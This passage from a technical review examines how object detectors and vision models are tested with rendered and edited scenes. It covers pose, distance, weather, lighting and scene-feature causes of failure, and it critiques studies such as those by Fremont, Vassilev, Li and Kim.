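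A raised camera changes a car's apparent pitch much less, and current detectors seem to tolerate it. The real images in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* come from roadside cameras that look down on traffic. On these images, the version of YOLO26m trained on everyday photographs still drew boxes that fitted fairly well, although its IoU score does not count missed cars.

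### Distance or number of pixels?

In a render with a plain background and no haze, moving an object away changes little except its size in the image. The 81 percent failure rate for distance in the sensitivity test therefore mostly reflects image size. The failures include objects that appear too large as well as too small, and Alcorn and colleagues list a school bus too close to the camera among them. An object that just fills the frame at 8 units would show only a quarter of its width at 2 units.

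A tester can separate the effect of distance from that of size in pixels by keeping the scene fixed and changing the resolution. Chaar and colleagues trained detectors on CARLA images and found that accuracy fell with distance, but that an image size of 1,280 pixels improved it, most of all for distant objects. Higher resolution helps because each car covers more pixels. With the 640-pixel focal length used earlier, a car 1.5 metres tall and 60 metres away is 16 pixels tall. Doubling the resolution makes it 32 pixels tall, the same as a car at 30 metres in the original image.

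Detection also depends on more than an object's size in pixels. Chaar and colleagues attribute their detector's accuracy on traffic lights, which are small, to the lights' distinctive features. A report of failures at "long range" is therefore more useful if it also gives the missed cars' height in pixels, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a higher-resolution camera would remove the failures.

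### Newer networks and human observers

Ollikka and colleagues compared people with later networks on 51 kinds of object, rendered upright and in unusual rotations. Each answer was a choice between two names, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
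| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People easily recognized the rotated objects when they had unlimited time, taking two seconds on average, so the images contained enough information and the networks failed to use it. Some poses do not show enough to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen from a viewpoint that hides its structure.

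The test was hard for networks because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. The five vision networks averaged 54.2 percent accuracy on those images and 80.0 percent on the rest. In an earlier test, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses, far below Inception-v3's 97 percent failure rate, although the objects and the range of distances differed.

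More training data probably explains much of the improvement. EfficientNet learned from 300 million images, and *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on very large datasets were quite robust to unusual poses. The type of network seems to matter less, since Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between transformers and convolutional networks.

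In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) again searched for the worst pose, this time with vision-language models. Their program cuts an object out of a photograph, reconstructs it in three dimensions, rotates, shifts or scales it, and puts it back into the picture. GPT-4o answered 75.4 percent of questions correctly about the original photographs, 56.3 percent after random changes and 50.3 percent at the worst pose found. Random changes therefore account for about three quarters of the loss in accuracy. The reconstruction may cause some of that loss, because the comparison does not include objects that were reconstructed and put back in their original pose.

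The researchers also recreated poses with 12 real objects. The classifier OpenCLIP scored 100 percent on the objects in their natural state, 0 percent on the generated images and 51.3 percent on video frames of the recreated poses. The pose did cause failures, but the generated images exaggerated its effect.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show uneven progress. In *RotBench* (2025), models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually noticed that a picture was upside down, but had trouble telling clockwise quarter turns from counterclockwise ones. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read a rotated image but almost never correctly predicted what an upright image would show after rotation. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) used household objects to compare image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features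 for other models. DINOv3 generally handled unfamiliar viewpoints best, while SigLIP2 got much worse at extreme ones.

Like the models Alcorn and colleagues tested, many later models recognise objects less reliably in unusual rotations than upright. The 97 percent figure from that study does not apply to the later models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people as early as 2024. These later tests do not show how a current detector such as YOLO26 or RF-DETR responds to an overturned car. A tester could measure this with Scenic 3 by keeping the car's distance and surroundings fixed, rolling it in steps from 0 to 180 degrees, and repeating the series at several yaw angles.

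## How do light and weather change the errors?

On images from GTA V, a detector drew more than twice as many false boxes at midnight in the rain as at noon in the sun, but it missed only slightly more cars. In real photographs, detectors also draw more false boxes at night, and they miss many more cars. The difference probably depends both on the detectors' training images and on how well games and photo-editing programs imitate the night.

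### Sunny noon and rainy midnight

Fremont and colleagues wrote four programs, which place one, two, three and four cars on the road. They generated 1,000 images from each program and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000. They used another 50 images from each as a general test set. They also made two special test sets with fixed time and weather, one at sunny noon and the other at rainy midnight. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision and recall.

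| Test images | Precision | Recall | Missed cars per 100 | False boxes per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 83.1% | 92.6% | 7 | 19 |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% | 6 | 16 |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% | 7 | 35 |

At midnight, the detector missed only 7 cars per 100, so few of the 35 false boxes can be badly placed boxes that left a car unmatched. Most must be extra boxes on cars the detector had already found, or boxes where there was no car. Lights reflected in a wet road might have caused some of these, but the totals do not show where the boxes were.

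Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain less likely than sunshine. Darkness and rain changed together in the test, so their effects can't be separated. Two more test sets, one of dry midnights and one of rainy noons, would have made that possible.

### How a weather sweep works

A sweep separates the effects of different light and weather conditions by keeping the scene fixed and changing the weather settings in steps. CARLA stores the weather as a list of numbers, including cloudiness, precipitation, wetness, wind, fog density and two angles for the sun. The altitude angle is the sun's height above the horizon, so a negative value means the sun is below the horizon. The azimuth angle is the sun's direction around the horizon, which determines whether it shines into the camera or from behind it. *Bridging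 Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes how a program can save the positions of all vehicles in a clear run and then replay them in fog, rain and at night.

Vassilev and colleagues ran a large sweep of this kind for their stop-sign test, with the vehicle approaching at 30 miles per hour. They set cloud, rain and fog each to 0, 33 or 67 percent, and placed the sun at an altitude of −10, 23 or 57 degrees in one of three directions. These settings gave 243 combinations, and testing each at four levels of occlusion, from none to high, brought the total to 972 runs. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two sizes of DETR, all trained on COCO.

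To find the most harmful settings, Vassilev and colleagues drew a heatmap for each of the ten pairs of weather settings. The colour shows the spread of the confidence scores, which they treat as a sign of unreliable detection. For YOLOv8, the spread was largest in the densest fog with the sun below the horizon. Its average confidence also fell with each increase in fog, at all four degrees of occlusion. The curves of average confidence are safer evidence than the spread, because the spread can be small when performance is worst, and is zero if all five detectors miss the sign completely.

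The study identifies fog and low sun as the most harmful conditions, but the sun's lowest position in the first set is 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" there largely means night. One run in the second set uses the same angle but also has strong glare from a sun straight ahead. A sun that has set can't shine into a camera, so either the angle is a misprint or the renderer produced light that would not exist outdoors.

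### Weather on top of occlusion

In four of the published runs, the same ambulance partly hides the sign and only the weather and light differ. On a clear day, the detectors' average confidence reached the required 0.75 only 13.55 metres from the sign, although the vehicle needed 25.55 metres to stop. The distance fell to about 12.5 metres in heavy rain at night, and to 11 to 12 metres both in heavy rain by day and at night with cloud, rain and fog together. Worse conditions therefore delayed detection by at most about 2.5 metres, or a fifth of a second at the vehicle's speed, so the ambulance caused most of the delay in these examples.

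Rain at night also made recognition less steady. Average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later before it recovered.

The second set has 1,056 runs, with a wider range of weather and more obstacles, such as trees, poles and graffiti. Weather sometimes mattered much more in this set. When Vassilev and colleagues changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast, the average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in bright, clear weather. With the same sign in 71 percent fog and the sun at 10 degrees, it was about 0.02. Even the clear run stayed unsteady until the vehicle was about 8 metres away.

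In the check with a real vehicle, a car drove twice towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour, they recognised the sign early, but their average confidence briefly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign. Recognition can therefore be late and unsteady with a real camera too. The drives support the findings on occlusion, but they did not test those on fog and darkness because the weather was not varied.

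### Adding weather to real photographs

Testers can add weather to real photographs instead of rendering streets. Li and colleagues did this to all 7,481 labelled KITTI images with a method they call ALONSO. A program estimates the distance at every pixel, then adds fog, low light, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground. The cars and their correct bounding boxes stay the same.

Fog weakens the light from an object more the farther away it is. In ALONSO, the share of light that gets through is

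t = exp(−0.06 · s · d)

where s is the fog setting from 0 to 1 and d is the distance in metres. At a setting of 0.5, 55 percent gets through from a car at 20 metres, 30 percent from one at 40 metres and 5 percent from one at 100 metres. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of CARLA scenes with three measured levels of fog, define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5 percent of its contrast. By that definition, a setting of 0.5 means a visibility of about 100 metres, and the maximum means about 50. The low-light scale also runs from 0 to 1, but without a physical unit.

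Each effect has nine levels. Li and colleagues combined up to three effects at a time, but never rain with snow, which gave 4,201 settings. They required an F1 of at least 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached on the unedited photographs.

| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | F1 at fog 0.5 and full low light | Settings that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
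| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s was the best detector in clear conditions but the only one to miss the requirement in this combination of fog and darkness. A tester who chose by clear-weather score would have chosen the wrong detector for that setting. The setting is an exception, though, since YOLO11s met the requirement at 769 settings where Faster R-CNN did not, and the reverse happened at only 28.

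RT-DETR's low count partly reflects the choice of 0.65 as the required score. On the unedited photographs it scored only 0.049 above that, so a small loss was enough for it to fail. If the requirement had been 0.70, it would have failed even without any edits.

Two mild effects can also cause a failure together that neither causes alone. In three consecutive views from one KITTI drive, YOLO11s met the requirement with either fog or low light alone at 0.25. With both, it found two, one and two of the four cars that counted and drew no false boxes, giving F1 scores of 0.67, 0.40 and 0.67. It missed the nearest parked car in the second and third views. This failure came from missed cars, unlike most of the errors in the rainy game images.

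### Choosing the next weather setting

Three effects with nine levels each make 729 combinations, and testing one combination means running the detector on every photograph. Li and colleagues reduce the work with a Gaussian process, a common statistical model in Bayesian optimisation. It predicts the F1 for each untested combination, with a standard deviation.

From these two numbers, the program calculates the probability that a setting meets the requirement:

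p = Φ((predicted F1 − 0.65) / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) = 0.5. The remaining uncertainty about a setting is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. The program next tests the setting with the largest expected reduction in total uncertainty, including uncertainty about neighbouring settings.

For example, after seven tests of YOLO11s in fog and low light, the predicted F1 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078 and a 0.54 probability of a pass. The program estimated that a test there would remove 0.25 units of uncertainty about that setting and another 1.28 about the rest of the grid, more than any other candidate. The measured F1 was 0.643, a failure. A later test at fog 0.375 and the same low light gave 0.668, a pass. Linear interpolation between the two scores puts the pass limit at fog 0.465, or a visibility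 of about 107 metres.

The program stops when no more than a tenth of the settings remain uncertain after each of three updates in a row. With three effects, it needed 69 tests on average instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, it had misjudged at most 5 percent of the true failures and at most 5 percent of the true passes when it stopped. The other two trials tested Faster R-CNN in weather where the detector failed at only six or thirteen settings, and the program missed one of those failures each time. The program can easily miss a small region of failure even when its map is accurate overall.

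On new settings between the grid points, ALONSO made 23 wrong decisions in 9,120, compared with 132 for random testing. HiddenGems, an older method that also concentrates on the border between pass and failure, made 26. Most of the gain over random testing therefore seems to come from searching near that border, and little from ALONSO's formula.

### Results from another detector or another road

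Li and colleagues also measured the error from using one detector's weather limits for another. A detector's own map of these limits was wrong for 0.95 percent of settings, while another detector's map was wrong for 34.50 percent. Using a shared map for all three detectors, shifted up or down to suit each one, reduced the error to 12.32 percent with the same number of tests. Such a shift can correct for a detector that scores lower everywhere, but not for one that performs well in fog and badly in darkness.

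Limits carry over somewhat better between images from the same drive. From a clear photograph alone, ALONSO correctly predicted the result for 77.76 percent of weather settings, and for 81.95 percent after four tests on that photograph. But neighbouring frames in a drive often look almost the same, so predicting their results is easier than predicting results for a new road. When Li and colleagues held out a continuous stretch of road, copying the result from the most similar frame was wrong for 38.72 percent of settings, against 24.12 percent when they held out random frames. They do not determine whether the limits apply to natural weather on a new route.

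### Real fog, rain, snow and night

The ranking of dangers is different in real weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving photographs, and tested them on ACDC, a collection of road scenes in bad weather and at night. The table gives average precision for cars, out of 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

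| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.1 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
| YOLOv8m | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 63.9 |
| YOLO11m | 83.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 65.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 75.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| DETR | 38.9 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 25.5 |

Night reduced the scores by 22 to 34 percent, while fog made almost no difference except to DETR. At night, YOLO11m's precision fell from 85 to 69 percent and its recall from 76 to 60 percent, so for every 100 cars it drew about 27 false boxes instead of 13 and missed 40 cars instead of 24. False boxes also roughly doubled in the game, but misses did not rise sharply there. SqueezeDet had trained on images from the same game as its test images, in varied weather, whereas these detectors had trained only on clear days.

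The clear and bad-weather photographs come from different collections, so the roads and traffic changed along with the weather. Three of the five detectors scored slightly higher on cars in snow than on clear days. Snow is unlikely to help detection, so the ACDC images may be easier in other ways, and fog may reduce scores more than the table shows. The losses for buses and trucks at night look much worse, at 73 to 91 percent, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks.

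In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) compared day and night images within BDD100K, which avoids differences between datasets. They set YOLOv8x's confidence threshold on clear daytime images to miss no more than about 20 percent of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36 percent. Lower thresholds brought the night figure back to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Whether darkness leads to missed objects or false boxes therefore depends partly on the threshold the tester chooses.

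Confidence scores are little help in detecting the extra misses, because a detector scores only the boxes it draws. In Mahin and colleagues' test, the average gap between YOLO11m's confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its scores were still accurate at night.

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a production car camera with its own detection software on a closed track, under conditions that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating body, introduced for 2026. Night lighting harmed the camera's performance more than any other condition, reducing both its detection rate and the accuracy of its distance estimates. A radar on the same vehicle was not significantly affected. The track tests did not include rain, fog or glare, which Euro NCAP leaves to drives on public roads.

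### Why the three kinds of test disagree about fog and darkness

Darkness can appear to have almost no effect on detectors when it is added by editing photographs. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) started with 100 photographs and increased one effect at a time in steps of 2.5 percent. They recorded the first strength at which each of four detectors gave a different output than it had for the original photograph.

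| Images | Effect of fog | Effect of darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered stop sign, Vassilev and colleagues | One of the two most harmful conditions | One of the two most harmful conditions |
| Edited photographs, Pettersen and Zhu | First failure at 54 to 70% of full strength, on average | First failure at 89 to 99% of full strength, on average |
| Real photographs of cars, Mahin and colleagues | Score falls by 0 to 1%, or 11% for DETR | Score falls by 22 to 34% |

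The percentages in the second row are settings in an editing program, so 60 percent fog and 60 percent darkness are not equally severe. Still, the contrast with real night is striking. Darkening a daytime photograph does not add light from headlights and street lamps or move the shadows. A detector may work on a dim picture of a familiar street but fail when the light comes from different places.

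The editing program can also cause failures. Pettersen and Zhu found that confidence fell suddenly for all four detectors at about 40 and 60 percent rain, and at the first step of snow. They attribute these drops to the program, since four different detectors are unlikely to have the same weakness at the same setting.

For fog, density may explain the difference. The density of real fog can't be controlled, and Panwar and colleagues point out that real fog usually arrives together with changes in light and traffic. They count only about 1,000 foggy images in ACDC, none with a calibrated density. Labelling may matter as well. Edited images keep the boxes from the clear photograph, even for cars that the fog nearly hides, whereas a person labelling a foggy photograph may leave such cars out.

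Real photographs are the best evidence that a problem occurs on the road, but they rarely isolate its cause. They are also scarce. Taylor and colleagues report that the common test sets Foggy Driving and DAWN have 101 and 1,027 images, with DAWN covering fog, rain, snow and sand. Edited photographs and rendered scenes can isolate a cause if they reproduce the part of the weather that causes the errors.

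### Weather effects that simulators get wrong

Rain is one of the less realistic effects in the CARLA simulator. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compared CARLA 0.9.14 with a photograph of heavy rain, and replaced the simulator's streaks with thinner, paler ones because they were much more prominent than the thin, light grey streaks in the photograph. However, a more realistic image does not guarantee a better test. Panwar and colleagues found that standard measures of image quality poorly predicted how much a fog-removal program would help a detector. CARLA has no falling snow unless the tester adds it with other software.

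One factor in CARLA's source code dims the sun as it sinks, but by too little. With the default settings, the factor for a sun 10 degrees above the horizon is still about 98 percent of its value for a sun overhead. The factor never falls below 5 percent, whereas a comment in the code gives 0.4 percent for a real sun on the horizon. Other parts of the code may dim the scene further, so these figures do not give the final brightness of the image, but they are a reason to check it before drawing conclusions about dusk or glare.

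CARLA's cameras also produce sharp images at high speed, whereas a real camera would blur them, as Vassilev and colleagues note. This omission could matter because blur severely reduced detection when *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tested detectors on images with artificial camera faults. Large changes in brightness also severely reduced detection, but most of the detectors tolerated most scratches and dirt on the lens.

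The effect of water drops on the lens is harder to judge. Vassilev and colleagues report that CARLA's precipitation setting adds them together with puddles and falling rain, so a sweep of that setting can't show which of the three delayed recognition. Neither their sweep nor Li and colleagues' edits vary headlights or sensor noise separately, and how much each contributes to the losses on real night photographs remains unknown.

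## Which feature of a scene caused the failure?

A tester can look for the cause of a failure as in a weather sweep, by changing some features of the failing scene and keeping the others fixed. If the error usually disappears when the car's colour changes but persists when the whole scene moves to another street, the colour probably matters more than the street. The method works well when one feature causes the failure, but it can mislead when two features cause it together, and the best-known example shows signs of this.

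### One car, three boxes

Fremont and colleagues started from the scene in which SqueezeDet reported one car as three. Their published program sets the scene at noon in bright sun, with a pale pinkish-grey car, a model the game calls the Dominator, about 10 metres from the camera and to its right. The car's heading differs from the camera's by only about 7 degrees, but because the car is off to one side, the camera views it from about 27 degrees off its long axis, with part of its left side visible as well as the rear.

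They wrote nine variants of this program in three rounds and rendered 150 images from each.

| Round | What varied | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| 1 | Background | 50.5% |
| 1 | Position and heading, slightly | 62.8% |
| 2 | Position, with the car still close | 53.1% |
| 2 | Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| 2 | Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
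| 2 | Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| 3 | Position, with the car still close and the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| 3 | Position and car model, with the car still close | 58.6% |

Recall was at least 98.6 percent in every variant, so almost all the errors were extra boxes. Precision in the original image was 33.3 percent. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision most, and changing the background raised it least. With new backgrounds, SqueezeDet still drew about one extra box per car on average, so the error did not depend on the street in the original image.

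The second round tested the two parts of position, distance and angle, separately. When the car could appear at any distance and angle, precision was 67.5 percent. It fell to 58.9 percent when the viewing angle stayed the same and to 53.1 percent when the car stayed close. In the third round, precision was 52.4 percent when the angle stayed the same and the car stayed close. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure, and they later used images of close cars to retrain the network.

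The evidence for these three causes is uneven. Most images with one car have a precision of 1, 1/2 or 1/3, and by a rough calculation chance can produce a difference of about 5 points between two sets of 150 images. Fremont and colleagues cite a difference of 6.5 points (58.9 against 52.4) as confirmation that closeness has an effect. They call the effect of the car's model small among close cars, but that difference is nearly as large, at 5.5 points (58.6 against 53.1). Fixing the viewing angle made almost no difference among close cars.

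### What such comparisons can establish

If two programs differ in one setting and their failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, that setting affects the detector. But one setting can change many things in the image. Changing the car model, for example, changes the length, roofline, windows and lights, and any of these could have removed the extra boxes. Fremont and colleagues also changed model and colour together, so we cannot tell from the 80.3 percent which of the two mattered.

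Starting from a scene that the detector got wrong can also make every change look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector makes a certain error in one of every ten nearly identical scenes, depending on tiny details of the pixels. If the tester starts from a scene with the error, nine out of ten changes will remove it, whichever feature they alter. This may explain some of the rise from 33.3 percent. Comparing the variants with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the original image.

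Four of the results also suggest an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another.

| | Original background | Varied background |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and colour | 33.3% (one image) | 50.5% |
| Varied model and colour | 80.3% | 61.3% |

New backgrounds raised precision by 17.2 points for the original car but lowered it by 19 points for the other cars. The background therefore seems unimportant only if the tester never changes the car. The interaction is the difference between the two effects: (61.3 − 80.3) − (50.5 − 33.3) = −36.2 points. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single starting image, but the 19-point drop comes from two full sets of images.

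Changing one feature at a time can fail to identify the cause when more than one feature matters. Suppose a detector fails on any car that is either very close or very dark, and the tester starts with a car that is both. Moving the car away or repainting it a lighter color won't fix the error, because the other feature is still enough to cause it. The tester would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. If the detector instead fails only on cars that are both close and dark, either change removes the error, so each feature looks like the whole cause.

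Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but the work grows as quickly as it does for a grid. Two values for each of four features require 16 programs, or 2,400 images at 150 per program. The extra work can be worthwhile because such interactions occur. In an experiment with synthetic training images of industrial parts, *The Power of Light* (2026) traces poor results for one part, a cabin, to the combination of weak indirect light and a cluttered background, not to either one alone.

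### Learning rules from many scenes

Kim and colleagues automated the search for causes. They rendered 950 scenes from a scenario program, rather than starting from one failure, and recorded each scene's settings. They labelled a result correct if its F1 was above 0.8 and incorrect otherwise. One extra box is enough to fail a scene with one car, but a detector that misses one of four cars and makes no other error has an F1 of 6/7, or 0.86, and passes.

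They then used two standard methods to find short rules that predict the label. A decision tree splits the scenes at the value that best separates correct from incorrect results, such as a distance of 11 metres, and then splits each part again. Each path through the tree is a rule. The other method, called anchors, starts from one scene and searches for a few conditions under which the result almost always stays the same. This search needs many trials, so Kim and colleagues trained a fast statistical model to predict the label from the settings and used it in place of the game and the detector.

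The detector was again SqueezeDet, trained on 10,000 images from the game. For each of four programs, the table gives the rule that raised the failure rate most.

| Scene | Conditions in the rule | Failures in the original program | Failures under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car crossing a traffic island | Model is Pranger, distance at most 8.84 m, x coordinate at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
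| One car hiding another at a junction | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car nearer than 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, with the sunrise ahead | Up to 8:00, "neutral" weather, first car's heading at most 218°, little red in third car's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Four cars, one cutting in | Particular models for three cars, with limits on the colours of two | 10.4% | 57.3% |

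A tester can paste such a rule back into the program. For the traffic island, the tester restricts the car to the Pranger model, adds a limit on the x coordinate, and replaces the old distance limit of 20 metres with `require (distance from ego.position to otherCar) <= 8.84`. The revised program produces mostly failing scenes.

The revised programs also test whether the rule is an accident of the first 950 scenes, because Kim and colleagues rendered 500 new images from each one. The failure rates in the last column come from these images. With 500 images, the sampling error on 87.2 percent is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 34.7 percent. The researchers had also set aside another 950 scenes per program for testing, but the failure rules covered few of the failures there, and in some cases none. Such a rule therefore identifies a small region where failures are common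 and leaves most other failures unexplained.

The region can be extremely small. The game has 14 car models, so only about one random scene in 2,744 has the right three models for the four-car rule. The colour limits reduce this to about one in 180,000. Of the 950 scenes used for learning, probably only the search's starting scene satisfied the rule. The 57.3 percent failure rate on new images is real, but it hardly matters for the program as a whole. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87 percent of the original feature space, but this can't be the share of scenes that satisfy it.

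They also looked for rules that predict success. For the traffic island, the best rule required an x coordinate of at least −198.1, which raised the success rate from 65.3 to 89.4 percent. The 89.4 percent figure is probably slightly too high, because they chose the rule for its precision on the same test scenes.

The x coordinate itself has no effect on a detector. The camera in this program never moves, and Kim and colleagues explain that the condition amounts to a distance of more than 11 metres. If the camera were moved, the rule would be useless, although distance might still have an effect. At the junction, the conditions on time and weather appear in both the success rule and the failure rule, so they can't explain the difference. The distance to the first car, which is at least 11.3 metres in the success rule, is a much better candidate. A tester can find out which conditions matter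 by removing them from the program one at a time and rendering new images.

At the junction, the game sometimes placed pedestrians near the camera, although the program contained none, and SqueezeDet often labelled them as cars. The game did not record these pedestrians among the scene's features, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why the anchor method did worse than decision trees on this program.

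Both studies found more failures with close cars, the opposite of what most people would expect. But they used the same detector and the same game, so their agreement does not show that other detectors share the weakness.

### Combined controls and surface maps

The *3DB* framework lets a tester vary several features at once and then separate their effects. Its main experiments tested an image classifier, ResNet-18, on everyday objects. For example, the classifier usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size but failed at that size against one sunlit mountain background. Average accuracy at each size would have hidden this failure.

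The framework can also replace an object's surface without changing its shape, so it could test the effect of a car's paint separately from that of its body. Covering objects with animal-skin patterns reduced accuracy by 90 to 95 percent on images the classifier had previously got right. Animal skins are a much larger change than new paint, so this does not suggest that car detectors depend on colour to the same degree.

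A surface heatmap helps when the tester doesn't know which part of an object is responsible for the failure. The renderer records which point on the object each pixel shows. For every point, the program averages the classifier's accuracy over all the images in which that point is visible. For a coffee mug, accuracy was low when the inside was visible.

The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned to associate mugs with coffee, since photographs of mugs usually include it. To test this, they varied the mixture of water, milk and coffee in the mug while keeping each viewpoint fixed. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7 percent of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee. This experiment is stronger evidence than the heatmap. The inside of a mug is visible only when the camera looks down at it, so the heatmap alone can't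 separate the effect of the contents from that of the angle.

A larger version of this approach varies all the settings at random and uses regression to estimate how much each one contributes to failures. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, rendered 5,000 images per object while varying nine settings of the camera, light and background. Across 20 image classifiers, the camera's distance and elevation contributed most to failures. Before the test, the researchers confirmed that a standard classifier recognised each of the 2,618 objects in at least one view, so a badly made 3D model could not have caused all the failures on any object.

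### Describing failures when the settings are unknown

A photograph doesn't come with a list of scene settings, so a tester has to infer them from the image. Several recent systems use vision-language models to do this and then search for groups of failures with something in common.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) grouped a car detector's errors by visual similarity. For each error, a language model generated questions about the image, a vision-language model generated answers, and the language model then summarised the likely cause. The system found 13 groups. In one, the detector misclassified trucks and aircraft at airports as cars. In others, the errors came from buses, motorcycles, or cars on display with their bonnets open.

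Some of the explanations were wrong. The model attributed a group of errors involving very small chairs to fabric, spheres and wigs, because it did not identify size as the problem. Giving it the fraction of the image that each box filled did not reliably help. A renderer's settings would have given the distance directly. Two of the six experts who tried the system found that its explanations could be superficial.

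One expert searched for snowy scenes to find out whether snow caused errors. The group had five false boxes and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies three correct detections. The system had searched only the detector's errors for snow and then added correct detections that looked similar. It may therefore have left out snowy cars that the detector found easily, so the low scores are weak evidence that snow was the cause.

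Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) avoided this problem in *HiBug2* by describing correct detections as well as errors. They had GPT tag cars and pedestrians in KITTI photographs with attributes such as colour, visibility and background clutter, then checked combinations of three tags. A combination counted as a failure group if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. They found 4,808 such groups for YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the detector with the fewest.

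There are too many groups to investigate them all, and some probably look bad only by chance. A group needed only ten objects, and if 1 percent of harmless groups look this bad by chance, 10,000 harmless groups would produce about 100 false alarms. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86 percent on average across four detectors, which Chen and colleagues plausibly take as a sign that these objects are hard for any detector. But all four detectors were run on the same photographs, so a few unusually hard images could also put the same group near the bottom for each of them.

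*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fewer and more specific descriptions, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the description fits each object, and the program checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of failures that experts had grouped by hand, 73 percent of the ten best matches for each group were correct, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2. Results were also stable when the test corrected for the number of descriptions tried.

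The system rejected "very distant cars" as a failure group because errors did not rise steadily with the score. This is surprising, since Chaar and colleagues found that detection in CARLA became less accurate with distance. A possible reason is that the score measures the model's confidence in the description, not the distance in metres, so cars at 60 and 120 metres could both score close to 1. The system had too few examples of cars heavily hidden by trees to decide whether they were a failure group. With a scenario program, the tester could have set the distance exactly and rendered as many hidden cars as the test needed.

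Even when scenes are described correctly, it can be hard to tell which feature caused a failure if several occur together. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) warns that small size can dominate a search for weaknesses in pedestrian detection, because small pedestrians are often far away or partly hidden. A tester who finds many errors on pedestrians in dark clothes would first have to check whether those pedestrians were also smaller than the rest.

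Generated images are an option between photographs and rendered scenes. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested vehicle detectors on 5,453 generated aerial images. They edited some images to change one attribute, such as the season, and instructed the generator to preserve the others. Generators often depart from their instructions, so another model had to check the attributes afterwards. If the generator also moves a vehicle or changes its shadow while adding snow, the tester may still attribute the resulting error to the snow. The images also came without ground truth, so vision-language models proposed the boxes and people accepted or rejected them. The detectors repeatedly performed worst on urban and industrial scenes, as they did on real aerial images.

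## Does retraining on failing scenes repair the detector?

Retraining a detector on the scenes it got wrong usually raises its score on new scenes from the same generator. The gains on real photographs are smaller and less certain. In one comparison, deliberately hard examples helped no more than randomly placed ones. One image classifier learned the unusual poses of 30 known objects almost perfectly but still misnamed new objects of the same kinds in most poses.

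### Find, add, retrain, repeat

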